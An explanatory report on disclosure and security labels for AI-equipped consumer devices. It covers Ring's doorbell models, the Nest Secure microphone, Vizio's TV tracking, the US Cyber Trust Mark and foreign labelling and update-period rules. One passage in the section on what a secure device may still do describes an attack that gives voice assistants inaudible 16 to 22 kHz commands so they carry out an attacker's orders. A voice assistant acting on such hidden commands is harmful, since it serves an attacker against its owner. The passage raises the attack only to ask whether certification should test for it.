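# Disclosure labels for AI components inside consumer hardware

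## What can a buyer not see in a smart device?

A connected device is a consumer product that senses or acts on its surroundings and exchanges data over a network. Examples include connected doorbells, speakers, televisions, thermostats and vacuum cleaners, which the industry groups under the name Internet of Things (IoT). Many of these products also rely on an AI component, which is a part that uses a trained model to recognise, predict, decide or converse, either on the product's own chips or on a remote server. A buyer can see very little of this from the box. The usual proposal for informing buyers is a disclosure label, which gives standardised information about a product on the package, the device, the shop page or a linked web page.

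About a third of US adults have a smart speaker, meaning a speaker with a voice assistant, and smaller shares have a doorbell or thermostat with AI features, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Radio Ink's *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds* gives the speaker figure as 35%, from a February survey of 5,119 adults. For thermostats, doorbells and vacuums, the pollsters first asked people whether they had the device and then whether it had AI features, according to a chart note in Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). Owners can only report the AI they know about, so the shares for these devices probably measure awareness as much as ownership.

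### From the front door to the server

*Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik, 2023) describes the main parts that most of these products share. A small, low-power chip holds the processor and memory. Sensors, such as microphones and cameras, feed it information, and it controls actuators, such as locks, speakers and sirens. A network interface, most often Wi-Fi, connects the device to a network. Buyers cannot always tell from a product's name which sensors it has. Google's Nest thermostat senses light and motion as well as temperature and humidity, while an Amazon smart plug has no sensors.

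Ring, Amazon's home security brand, makes video doorbells with a feature called Alexa+ Greetings that lets Amazon's voice assistant talk to whoever rings. When someone walks up to the door, the doorbell detects motion and a video encoder compresses the picture into frames. Newer models then encrypt each frame, with a key that changes every five minutes, and send it to Ring's servers. Older models lack the hardware for this, so Ring adds that layer of encryption when the video arrives.

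A company can process a camera's encrypted video only if it has the keys. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a scheme, gradually becoming the company's default, in which Ring keeps a copy of the keys for 24 hours and then deletes it. During that time Ring's servers can unlock the video and run models on it. Ring uses object detection to decide whether to send the owner an alert, and other models to describe the clip or make it searchable. After 24 hours, Ring can process the clip only if the owner's app supplies the key again, which it does when the owner plays an old recording or uses a feature that needs one.

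The doorbell then speaks to the visitor. Amazon says the system judges who is there from what people are wearing, holding or doing, so it can tell a courier with a parcel from a neighbour dropping by. The assistant also needs speech recognition, to turn the visitor's words into something it can process, and a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce language. It combines the camera's description, the visitor's words and the owner's standing instructions ("leave weekend deliveries by the back door") into a spoken reply.

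The doorbell's most demanding AI processing almost certainly runs outside the device. Iqbal, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, explained in a piece published by the university that smart speakers and phones lack the processing power for large AI models, which is why Amazon wants the recordings on its servers. Iqbal was discussing Alexa on Echo speakers and phones, but a doorbell is unlikely to have more computing power than those devices.

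The visitor has dealt with person detection, speech recognition and a language model, perhaps none of them in the doorbell itself. Whether they run at all depends on choices the owner makes after buying. Greetings works on two doorbell models, and only with Ring's premium subscription and with video descriptions switched on. Ring does not offer its video search in Illinois because of state law. Two buyers of the same doorbell can therefore end up with quite different amounts of AI, which makes it hard to print an accurate label on the box.

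### In the device or in the cloud

The model can run inside the product (on-device processing) or on the company's servers (cloud processing). With cloud processing, the raw sound or video has to leave the home first.

Unlike Ring, Google moved object detection onto the device in its 2021 Nest cameras and doorbells, where a dedicated chip runs a model up to 7.5 times a second (Zhu and Senepin, 2021, *11 things to love about the new Nest Cam and Doorbell*). In *Ask a Techspert* (Grippi, 2021), one of the engineers explains that several models run inside the camera. One draws a box around each person, animal, vehicle or package in the video frames. If the owner has turned on face alerts, the camera also compares any face it finds with the ones the owner has labelled, again on the device. It can mistake a crawling child for an animal, or a statue for a person.

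"On-device" describes where the analysis happens. A camera can analyse a frame itself and still upload it, so the phrase doesn't mean that the video stays at home. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* cites an abduction in Tucson, Arizona, in January 2026. The victim had a Nest doorbell with no paid subscription, but investigators still recovered footage of a suspect from leftover data in backend systems.

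Video can also leave the home without the company being able to watch it. With Ring's optional end-to-end encryption, only the owner's phones, tablets and browsers hold the keys. Ring still stores the video, but its models cannot process it, so video search, video descriptions and cloud-based alerts stop working. For the older version of this option, Ring's support page says that users also lose person detection and Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature. The page's list is a good disclosure of which functions require Ring to process readable footage, but few shoppers will look there.

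Where a device processes data can also change. Some Echo owners could once choose to have voice commands processed on the speaker itself. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025 as it expanded Alexa's generative AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

### Security, data and AI are separate subjects

A label for a smart device could cover at least three subjects, which people tend to group together as "transparency." The answer for the doorbell is different for each subject. The answers below draw on Ring's documents and the Mozilla Foundation review.

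| Subject | What a buyer might ask | The Ring doorbell |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and its security | Does it work offline? How long will the maker promise security updates (the support period)? | No offline mode; firmware updates install themselves once the doorbell is on Wi-Fi |
| Data collection | Which sensors does it have? What leaves the home, and who can see it? | Camera and microphone; Ring stores video for 1 to 180 days, as the owner chooses |
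| Presence and function of AI | What does a model recognise or decide, and where does it run? | People, faces, descriptions, search and conversation, largely on servers and depending on settings and subscription |

Labelling efforts for smart devices have mostly focused on security. *Ask the Experts* (Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) found few references to data privacy in earlier guidelines and proposals for connected devices. A 2019 British plan for mandatory labels covered only default passwords, a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and the lifetime of security updates. The US Cyber Trust Mark is also a security label. A security label on a doorbell can be accurate without mentioning that the doorbell recognises faces, because face recognition is not a security flaw. Some laws instead require a product to disclose that it is an AI, but a product can comply with them without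 giving its buyer any information about passwords or updates.

### The microphone in Nest Secure

Google began selling Nest Secure, a home alarm system, in the fall of 2017. 9to5Google reported that the Google Store listing for the hub mentioned motion, proximity and tamper detection but not its microphone. The product specifications still omitted the microphone in January 2019, according to SecurityWeek.

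On 4 February 2019, Google announced that owners of its Nest Secure alarm system could now use the hub as a speaker for its voice assistant, Google Assistant. Because the assistant takes spoken commands, customers learned from the announcement that the hub had a microphone. The product had been on sale for 18 months. Google admitted the omission about two weeks later, after a query from Business Insider, according to Fortune (2019). The company said it had never meant the microphone to be a secret and should have listed it.

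Google said it had built the microphone into its Nest security system for possible later features, such as detecting broken glass, and that the microphone stayed off unless a user enabled it (Telford, 2019, *Google failed to notify customers it put microphones in Nest security systems*). One privacy specialist responded that someone could still have hacked it.

A list of sensors on the box would have disclosed this, but a label about AI might not have. The hub had no voice assistant when it went on sale in 2017, so a label saying so would have been true then but out of date in February 2019, even though the hardware had not changed.

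### The televisions that watched back

A buyer can see a television's screen but not the software running on it. In February 2017, Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle charges by New Jersey's attorney general and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The charges concerned software on 11 million televisions.

According to an FTC post for businesses, Vizio's televisions collected a selection of on-screen pixels every second, which Vizio matched against a database of programmes, films and advertisements. Because this method used the picture itself, it could identify what was playing from DVDs, cable, streaming and over-the-air broadcasts. It produced as many as 100 billion data points a day. Vizio also gave owners' IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) to data aggregators, who matched them to a person or household. Its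 contracts prohibited identifying anyone by name but allowed details such as age, income and education. Advertisers and others bought the viewing histories.

Vizio had partly disclosed its tracking through a setting called "Smart Interactivity", which it described as enabling "program offers and suggestions". The regulators alleged that this description was far too vague to alert anyone, and the feature did not provide the offers and suggestions either. An on-screen notice in 2016 disappeared after 30 seconds, according to *Smart TV Manufacturer "Smarting" after $2.2 Million Privacy Enforcement* (Rosenfeld and Hutnik, 2017). The settlement required Vizio to disclose the collection prominently, to get express consent before collecting and sharing viewing data, and to delete most of the data it had.

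A disclosure label could have missed this tracking for two reasons. Vizio installed the software remotely on older sets, so some televisions began tracking their owners only after they were bought. The FTC's account also describes a database match and does not mention a trained model, so a label that covered only AI could have left the tracking out.

### When the notice arrives

Disclosure can affect which product someone buys only if it comes before the purchase. Emami-Naeini and colleagues concluded from earlier research that buyers get little or no privacy and security information at that stage, although almost all the participants in one interview study wanted it.

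Disclosures made during setup reach buyers after they have paid for the device and may have drilled into the door frame to mount it. The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer found that Ring's setup process did not mention the difference between its default encryption and end-to-end encryption. The process also automatically enrolled the owner in a 30-day trial of AI features, so cloud processing began before the owner had made any real decision. Google handles setup better for its newer AI-written camera descriptions. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the owner has to read and accept a set of disclosures before turning them on.

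A device can give notice while it is in use. Google's cameras have a green light that shows when they are processing or streaming video. This is useful, but because the light covers both activities, it cannot show whether the camera is matching faces.

Bystanders are people a device records or analyses who neither bought it nor set it up. A courier at the door has not seen the device's box or app. A visitor to the talking doorbell hears a voice, but is not told that a model has already sorted visitors by their clothes. Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, reported on a class action alleging that Ring's Familiar Faces feature captures the facial data of visitors who never agreed to it.

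Jakkamsetti and colleagues noticed that security guidelines address device owners, who mostly know what they have installed, so they built a prototype for everyone else. Their device regularly broadcasts a signed description of its sensors, actuators and purpose over Wi-Fi, and an app on a nearby phone displays it. The broadcast comes from a protected region of the chip, so it continues even if an attacker takes over the rest of the software. The system only works if makers choose to take part, so it would presumably not reveal hidden cameras in rented rooms.

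### Kinds of label, kinds of checking

Labels come in a few basic forms. A pass-or-fail mark is a logo showing only that a product met a fixed set of requirements. It is quick to read but doesn't help a shopper choose between two products that both carry it. A graded label rates products on a scale, such as one to four stars. This allows comparison, but whoever sets the grades must decide how much a hidden microphone should count against good encryption. A layered label puts a short version on the package and links to fuller details online, usually by QR code. Emami-Naeini and colleagues designed a layered label after consulting 22 experts, who mostly wanted the package to carry only what ordinary buyers would understand and care about.

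Whatever form a label takes, its claims can be self-declared or certified by a third party. In a self-declaration, the maker states that its own product meets the requirements, with no outside check. For third-party certification, an independent body decides based on test results. The IoT Security Foundation, for example, published a framework with five levels of compliance that companies could use to certify themselves, so a product could carry a fine-grained rating that no outsider had tested. A British government report argued that security should not be left to industry self-regulation because makers had too little incentive to follow good practice.

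## How do security labels for connected devices work?

An insecure connected device can harm people other than its owner. Attackers take over large numbers of cameras, printers and baby monitors and use them to flood a website with traffic. Such attacks increased fivefold over 2022 and 2023, according to a Nokia figure quoted in the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The owner of a hijacked baby monitor may not notice anything wrong, and a shopper comparing two monitors can't tell which is easier to hijack.

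That document is the order that created the US Cyber Trust Mark. It was issued by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications in the US. The mark is a government logo for connected devices that meet a set of security requirements. It is pass-or-fail and requires third-party certification, and a QR code beside it links to more details. No product on sale carries the mark yet.

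Makers can choose whether to take part. Some commenters wanted the FCC to make the mark compulsory, and the FCC acknowledged that a voluntary programme "could limit its adoption and impact", at least at first. But it expected that a voluntary programme would start sooner and that consumer demand would spread the mark over time.

### Which products qualify

To qualify, a device must be able to connect to the internet, even if it is currently offline. It must also transmit radio signals by design and have at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface. Examples include home security cameras, fitness trackers, baby monitors, garage door openers and internet-connected appliances, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

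The programme excludes medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, as well as motor vehicles and their equipment, because other agencies already have authority over their cybersecurity. It also excludes industrial and business products, and communications equipment that the FCC lists as a national security risk.

Wired devices don't qualify either, because the FCC based the programme largely on its legal authority to prevent radio interference and so started with products that transmit. It linked security to interference by arguing that hackers can hijack large numbers of wireless devices and use them to jam signals. A secure wired camera may therefore lack the mark. The FCC rejected the objection that this would confuse shoppers, reasoning that many wireless products will also lack the mark in the early years.

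The mark covers a whole product, which includes the device and anything else the buyer needs to use it beyond its basic functions, such as a phone app, a hub or a cloud service. For the Ring doorbell, that would include Ring's servers.

The Cyber Trust Mark rules exclude outside components that the maker does not control, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that sells a talking toy but rents the language model from another firm might therefore be able to leave the model out of its certification.

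### From ten criteria to a certified product

The security requirements start from ten criteria written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Six of them apply to the product:

- **Identification:** customers can identify the product, and the product keeps an inventory of its connected components.
- **Configuration:** only authorised people and services can change the settings, and they can restore a secure default.
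- **Data protection:** the product protects the data it stores and sends from unauthorised access, disclosure and changes.
- **Access control:** only authorised users and services can get in through its local and network interfaces.
- **Software updates:** the product receives them through a secure mechanism.
- **Awareness:** the product helps to detect security incidents.

The other four apply to the maker, which must document the product's security, accept questions and reports about it, publish security information, and teach customers to use the product securely.

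A laboratory cannot test a product against these criteria as they stand. "Protects data", for example, describes a result but not how to test for it. TÜV SÜD, a testing company, told the FCC that the criteria lacked the detail needed for repeatable tests. The FCC agreed that someone had to turn them into standards and test procedures, probably with a separate package for each type of product. It gave this job to a lead administrator, a private body that coordinates the programme and makes recommendations for the FCC to approve. The first lead administrator submitted initial recommendations, which the FCC was still reviewing when it named a successor in April 2026.

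Once the standards exist, certification will have two steps. The maker first has the product tested by an accredited laboratory that the lead administrator recognises. This can be an independent laboratory, one run by a label administrator, or the maker's own. The laboratory writes a report on whether the product meets the standards.

The maker then sends the report with an application to a Cybersecurity Label Administrator, one of several private certification bodies that the FCC approves. The administrator checks the application and grants or refuses permission to use the label. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the maker must correct the faults before reapplying. If the maker hides an earlier refusal, the new application will be denied. A maker can appeal a refusal, first to the administrator and then to the FCC, but it cannot use the label in the meantime.

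The FCC rejected requests to let manufacturers declare their own compliance, so an outside body makes the final decision even when the manufacturer has done its own testing. Laboratories and administrators charge fees, and the administrators share the lead administrator's costs. The FCC does not intend to contribute any money.

### What the QR code leads to

The label has to be easy to see, for example on the package, and the mark may not appear without its QR code. USTelecom, a telecommunications trade association, pointed out that a buyer who must open the box to read about a product may lose the chance to return it. The electronics maker Logitech opposed the code because it could crowd the packaging and cashiers might scan it by mistake. The FCC kept the code because the web page it links to can be updated after the box has left the factory, for example if a product loses its certification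 while it sits in a warehouse with the mark already printed on the box.

The QR code opens a page from a public registry. There is no central database behind it. Each maker supplies the information about its own products through a common software interface, which displays it in the same form for every product. The FCC requires these entries:

| Subject | What the registry must show |
|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the product and the manufacturer |
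| Certification | Date and current status; the administrator that approved the label; the laboratory that tested the product |
| Secure setup | How to change the default password, or a statement that the user can't; how to configure the device securely |
| Updates | Whether they install automatically and, if not, how to get them |
| Support period | The date until which the maker promises to fix critical vulnerabilities, or a statement that the device is unsupported |
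| Parts lists | Whether the maker keeps an inventory of the product's software and hardware components, but not the inventory itself |

The end-of-support date is probably the most useful entry for an ordinary buyer. The FCC chose to put it in the registry, where the maker can later extend it. The agency had considered printing an expiry date on the label, but British research found that consumers did not understand what such a date meant, and participants in an Australian study thought the device would stop working on that day. The FCC also asked the lead administrator to consider whether the end-of-support date should appear on the label itself, since shoppers who don't scan the code won't see it in the registry.

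The required entries don't tell a buyer which sensors a product has, what data it collects, who receives the data or whether the product contains AI. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2023) had asked the FCC to make manufacturers disclose a device's sensors, the data they collect and who has access to it. The FCC postponed the decision and told its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, which runs the programme, to consider whether manufacturers should list sensors, data collection and sharing with third parties. It also asked the lead administrator whether information about sensor data would be useful on the label. Neither list of possible additions includes AI.

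This omission is surprising because the FCC used consumers' worries about data to justify the programme. It cited survey research by Consumer Reports in which more than half of respondents were concerned about the information connected devices collect, and a majority thought it important to know what the data was and who companies shared it with. The FCC said its label would provide "that missing piece", but the registry it later designed covers updates and not what data a device collects or who receives it.

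The FCC's main reasons for choosing a smaller registry than the one first proposed were cost and speed. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, said the fuller version would impose "significant, unmeetable burdens". The FCC also worried about overwhelming shoppers. These concerns are reasonable for a long list of technical details, but they apply much less to a short one such as "camera, microphone, motion sensor". Makers already know which sensors are in their products, and shoppers can easily understand the list.

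Makers can still print such information elsewhere on the package. The FCC did not let them add it to the registry page at their own discretion, because it wanted every page to have the same entries. Those entries could still change before the first label appears. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC's latest consultation covers how to display registry information, as well as the label's design and placement.

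### Three years without a labelled product

The White House announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023, and the FCC proposed rules the following month. The commissioners approved the order unanimously in March 2024, and it took effect that August. In December 2024 the FCC announced that UL Solutions, a product-testing company, would be the lead administrator.

In June 2025, the FCC paused the programme because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing locations in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. Friedman (2025) reported in *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program* that by November the national security review was winding down and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, expected a consultation on the technical requirements "relatively soon". But UL withdrew in December.

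Techdirt's *Brendan Carr’s Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC ‘Internet Of Things’* (2025) blamed the FCC's chairman for the delay. The review was slow, but the concern behind it was serious, because administrators will handle sensitive details about how products work. Garmin, which makes fitness trackers, had warned the FCC during the original consultation that sharing these details with any third party was a security risk.

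In April 2026 the FCC gave the job to the ioXt Alliance, which already certifies connected devices and cites its experience of running a public device registry as one of its qualifications. In August, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) added two more administrators. A conditionally approved body cannot authorise the label until it signs a trademark agreement with the FCC, produces a plan for managing its own cybersecurity risks, and obtains accreditation for this programme. It cannot complete that accreditation until the FCC sets up the process with accrediting bodies.

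The FCC published a notice on 27 October 2026 and put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge of the rollout. Comments are due by 23 December. Under the main proposals, makers would renew their certification every three years, and baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks after going on sale (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). The registry page might appear in English and Spanish, and the QR code might lead to a government-hosted address.

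FCC commissioner Trusty hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026). The official goal is 2027, which will be tight because the security controls and testing methods were both still undecided at the end of October. Once the FCC adopts them, administrators will have up to six months to become accredited before they can start approving products. If the FCC adopts the standards in the second half of 2027 and the administrators need the full six months, no label will appear that year.

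### Labels in Singapore, Finland, Germany and Japan

Other countries have moved faster. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a label with four levels in October 2020. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic requirements, such as no shared default passwords and a supply of software updates |
| 2 | Evidence that the maker considered security throughout development, for example by analysing likely threats |
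| 3 | An approved laboratory analyses the product's software for weaknesses |
| 4 | An approved laboratory's testers try to break into the product |

For the first two levels, the agency reviews the maker's own declaration and supporting evidence. Laboratory testing starts at the third level. A four-star label therefore differs from a one-star label in the kind of evidence behind it as well as the amount of security.

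The scheme is voluntary for most products, but home Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore have had to meet at least the lowest level since 2021. It makes sense to regulate routers because the other connected devices in a home usually send their data through one.

Finland introduced a pass-or-fail label in 2019, before Singapore's. A product has to pass an outside security inspection to get it. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also has a pass-or-fail label, but grants it based on the maker's declaration, which the office checks for plausibility. It can then examine products already on the market. In both countries, the European Union's compulsory security rules apply whether or not a product has a label.

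Japan's labeling scheme, JC-STAR, opened in March 2025 and has four levels. Makers declare their own compliance for the lower two, while the upper two require an independent evaluation.

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's label as proof that a product meets its own requirements, so the maker doesn't have to repeat the whole process. Singapore made such agreements with Finland in 2021 and Germany in 2022. The Finnish and German labels both mean that a product passed, but Singapore treats the Finnish label as equivalent to the third level of its own label and the German one as equivalent to the second.

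The United States has so far agreed only to work towards recognition. Japan announced in 2023 that it would cooperate with the US to make their labels compatible, and in January 2024 the US and the European Union adopted an action plan aimed at mutual recognition. Other governments can't compare the American requirements with theirs until the FCC has adopted some. Makers may be able to test a product once for several markets without waiting for governments. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body, told the FCC that its certification programme already met the NIST criteria, the main European standard and Singapore's requirements.

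### One mark or several grades

The FCC chose a pass-or-fail mark, as NIST had recommended, because it thought shoppers would find one easiest to understand. LG Electronics compared the mark with Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient appliances, and argued that simply showing that a device meets a government standard would be enough to move both buyers and makers towards better security. A single mark was also quicker to introduce, and the FCC hoped that people who learned to recognise it would take more interest in the details.

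Canada supported grades, arguing that a low first level would let small companies with few resources into the scheme and that higher levels would give companies a reason to keep "climbing the ladder". Another commenter suggested different colours for different support periods. Others wanted to keep a single mark on the box and show the grades only after a shopper scanned the QR code.

The FCC replied to Canada that if the lowest grade required less than the planned baseline, products with weak security would carry a government label. If the lowest grade matched the baseline and the higher grades required more, it said, small companies would find it no easier to take part.

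This addresses Canada's argument about small companies but not the one about incentives. Grades above the baseline would still reward a company for doing more than the minimum. The FCC replied that makers can advertise their extra security separately. But nobody would certify those claims, so a careful maker would have to rely on advertising to distinguish its camera from one that barely passed. In Singapore, the same maker could show that professional testers had tried and failed to break into its camera.

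In a voluntary scheme, the maker of a low-graded product might do better with no label at all. A shopper may read one star out of four as a bad result, even though the product has met every basic requirement and the unlabelled one beside it is not known to have met any. Compulsory labelling, which Singapore applies to routers, solves this problem because every product on the shelf has a grade.

A Carnegie Mellon University study submitted to the FCC found that labels of different complexity vary in effectiveness, but it did not argue against a pass-or-fail mark. Purchase experiments provide more direct evidence. Judging by the arguments alone, I think the colours for support periods are the most promising of the graded proposals. A support period is a single number, so no one has to weigh it against other qualities, and it differs between products that all pass the same test.

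### What a secure device may still do

Good security protects privacy by making it harder for strangers to watch through a baby monitor or steal recordings from a server. But NIST's data protection criterion deals with *unauthorised* access, and the company that sells the device normally authorises its own access in the terms of use.

A Vizio television could have deserved a security mark while sending Vizio data about its owner's viewing every second. The tracking itself would not have broken any of the ten criteria if the television had encrypted that data in transit and accepted software only from Vizio.

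The criteria also leave out much of what an AI component does, such as a doorbell's face recognition. They don't cover a model's recognition mistakes or what a talking toy may say to a child. A graded security label would not help, because four stars would mean that outsiders find it very hard to reach the data, however much of it the company collects.

Some security problems involve a device's AI. One commenter described to the FCC an attack that gives voice assistants commands at frequencies between 16 and 22 kilohertz, which most adults cannot hear. The speech recognition works as intended, but the assistant carries out an attacker's commands. NIST's access control criterion covers local and network interfaces, and it is not obvious whether a microphone counts as one. Whether a product with the Cyber Trust Mark will have to resist such commands depends on test procedures that the FCC has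 not yet adopted.

The criteria rightly require a secure way to deliver software updates, since a device that no one can update stays vulnerable to every flaw found after its sale. But makers also use updates to add features, as Google did with Nest Secure and Vizio did with its older televisions. An update could add a voice assistant to an alarm hub that has the Cyber Trust Mark, and the registry as the FCC designed it in 2024 has no entry where the maker would have to mention the assistant or the microphone.

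## What must makers disclose about sensors, data and updates?

The Cyber Trust Mark is voluntary, but the European Union requires sellers to explain what data a connected product generates, and Britain and Australia require makers to publish the date security updates will end. American lawmakers have focused on microphones and cameras, but their broadest measure, a bill that reached the Senate in April 2025, has not become law.

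### What the product records

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives people who buy or rent a connected product a right to the data it generates. Nobody can ask for data they have never heard of, so Article 3 requires an explanation in advance. The duty falls on whoever sells, rents or leases the product, "which may be the manufacturer", in the wording reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 3 Data Act*. That is often a shop, and it must give the information before the customer enters into the contract. Someone buying a robot vacuum cleaner should learn:

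- what types of data the product can generate, in what format and roughly how much
- whether it generates data continuously and in real time
- whether it can store the data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long
- how the owner can view, download or erase the data.

Many products also depend on a digital service, such as an app. Before the customer signs up, the provider must say what data it expects to receive, what it will use the data for and whether it intends to let other companies use it. It must also explain how to end any sharing and tell users they can complain to a regulator, according to an extract of the article published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy.

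This comes close to the information that Consumer Reports wanted the FCC to require. But the act's recitals, which explain how to interpret an EU law, narrow what must be disclosed. One excludes information that a company infers from the data with complex proprietary algorithms, which seems to include a doorbell's identification of a visitor as a courier. Another excludes data that a product generates when its user records, transmits, displays or plays content. Read literally, that could exclude a doorbell's video and a television's viewing history, so it is doubtful that the act would have exposed Vizio's tracking.

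The seller does not have to print any of this on the box. A recital suggests putting the information at a stable web address, which the seller can give to customers as a link or a QR code. This resembles a layered label, but the act sets no standard layout, so two shops can describe the same vacuum cleaner differently.

Most of the act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Data Act*. Makers must also design products put on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily get at their data. According to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Data Act*, the obligations generally do not apply to data from products made by very small and small companies, so a start-up's talking toy might come without these notices. Each member state sets its own penalties. Where personal data is involved, data protection authorities can also impose fines up to the limits in the EU's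 general privacy law, which are €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the updates will stop

A camera that no longer gets security updates looks the same as before and may work just as well. Three sets of rules therefore make the support period public.

| Rules | What the maker must disclose, and when | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 | The month and year in which support ends, at the time of purchase | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
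| UK product security rules, since 29 April 2024 | A minimum support period with an end date, published where anyone can read it and shown prominently if the maker sells the product on its own website | Fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues |
| Australian smart device rules, for products made since 4 March 2026 | Much the same as in the UK | Orders to comply, to stop supplying the product or to recall it |

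The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will go furthest, because it also regulates how long support must last. Makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. The information that accompanies the product must state when support ends. According to the annexes reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, it must also explain how to set the product up securely, install updates and remove personal data before disposal. When support ends, the maker must notify users if the product makes that technically feasible.

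The act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to tell public authorities within 24 hours about serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance a few weeks before this deadline. Makers must also warn affected users, but this helps people who already own the product, not someone choosing one in a shop.

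Britain's rules came earlier and require less. The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) contains the first security requirements that ministers set under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. A maker must publish its support period free of charge, in English that a reader without technical knowledge can understand. If it sells the product on its own website, it must display the support period as prominently as the product's main characteristics. The maker can extend the period but cannot shorten it.

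The British rules cover smartphones but exempt laptops, desktop computers and most tablets without a mobile connection. They also exempt medical devices, smart meters and vehicles, which other rules cover. An amendment now lets makers comply, including with the duty to publish the support period, by holding a voluntary security label from Singapore (any level) or Japan (the lowest level).

The British rules set no minimum support period. A maker that promises updates for six months and publishes the end date complies with them. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would set a minimum for smart home technology. Kate Dearden, a business minister, replied that it had no current plans to do so (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The policy relies on buyers noticing a short support period and choosing another product.

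The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025) follow the British model closely but exempt smartphones and all tablets. They also require sellers to supply each product with a statement of compliance, in which the maker declares its own compliance and states the support period.

Under the official guidance in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*, a maker cannot publish the end date for updates only in the statement of compliance or on a regulatory page, because a shopper should not need to know that the law exists to find the date. If a maker describes the product on a comparison page, a product page and a checkout page, the date must appear on all three. The guidance also suggests saying that a device will receive updates "until at least 30 June 2028", which should help prevent the misunderstanding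 of expiry dates that worried the FCC.

### What makers actually publish

The largest American check is the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). In September and October 2024, FTC staff looked for the support periods of 184 products from different makers, in 64 categories from baby monitors to grills. They chose most of the products from lists of devices that PCMag and Consumer Reports had tested. For each product, they searched as a shopper would, spending up to three minutes on the maker's product page and then up to three more on Google.

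The product page gave no support period or end date for 163 of the 184 products, or 88.6%. Some of the other 21 pages used vague phrases such as "lifetime technical support" or "continuous software updates". Google searches found this information for 60 products, including 43 whose product pages didn't give it. For 30 of those 43, it was elsewhere on the maker's website, often in the support pages. Neither the product page nor the Google searches provided it for 120 products, or about 65%.

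Even a published answer could be wrong. Two companies promised "lifetime" support on their product pages, but their support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one device and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. In another case, the staff got a Google AI-written summary that mistook a device's battery life of three to six months for the length of time it would get updates.

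The United States doesn't generally require companies to publish a support period, so the FTC's study measured what they disclose without a specific rule and can't show whether such a requirement would work. The staff also didn't open linked manuals or warranties, so they may have missed information there, but a shopper who looked for only three minutes would have missed it too. The sample came largely from lists of recommended products, and makers of less well-known devices may well disclose less.

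FTC staff argued that existing law might already apply. US law requires written warranties on products costing more than $15 to be available before purchase and to state clearly what they cover. A company that offers a warranty without disclosing how long the software will last may be breaking that law. It may also be deceiving customers if it implies that a product will work for years but doesn't say when necessary updates will end. These arguments would let the FTC act case by case, but they wouldn't require companies to put the date in the same place on every product page.

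Britain provides early evidence of how makers respond to a compulsory rule. Within days of the law taking effect, the consumer organisation Which? contacted makers and checked their websites. It received no response from 29 of 128 brands (23%) and found no published policy for them, according to its *How long will your smart tech last?*. Another 23 brands had unclear policies, and 76 (59%) had policies Which? considered compliant, according to STV News' *Big tech brands selling customers short on security*. Most brands had put the policy in a remote part of the website or in a technical compliance document, and some promised only a year of support.

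The British 59% and the 11% of American product pages that gave a date are not comparable, so the difference can't be credited to the law. Which? counted brands, asked them directly and accepted policies from anywhere on their websites, while the FTC counted products and looked mainly at each product's page. The British check also came too early to show how companies behave once a regulator starts enforcing the rule.

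Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán provide better evidence on enforcement in *Missing, Present and Conflicting* because they compared shops under different rules. They examined 34,187 product pages at European online shops, including Amazon and the Chinese marketplace Temu. At each shop, they first checked by hand the top 20 listings for cameras, printers, speakers, televisions and watches. Where they found update information, they used software to collect many more pages.

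The two Dutch shops in the larger sample gave a support period for between 15% and 92% of products, depending on the type of device. The Dutch consumer authority has required large online retailers to show these periods since 2020. Amazon gave one for 0.4% of products, even though its product pages had a field for it, and Temu gave none. Across Europe, shops gave a period for between 20% and 100% of televisions, a higher share than for other devices. EU energy labelling rules already require makers to enter the update period for televisions in a public database.

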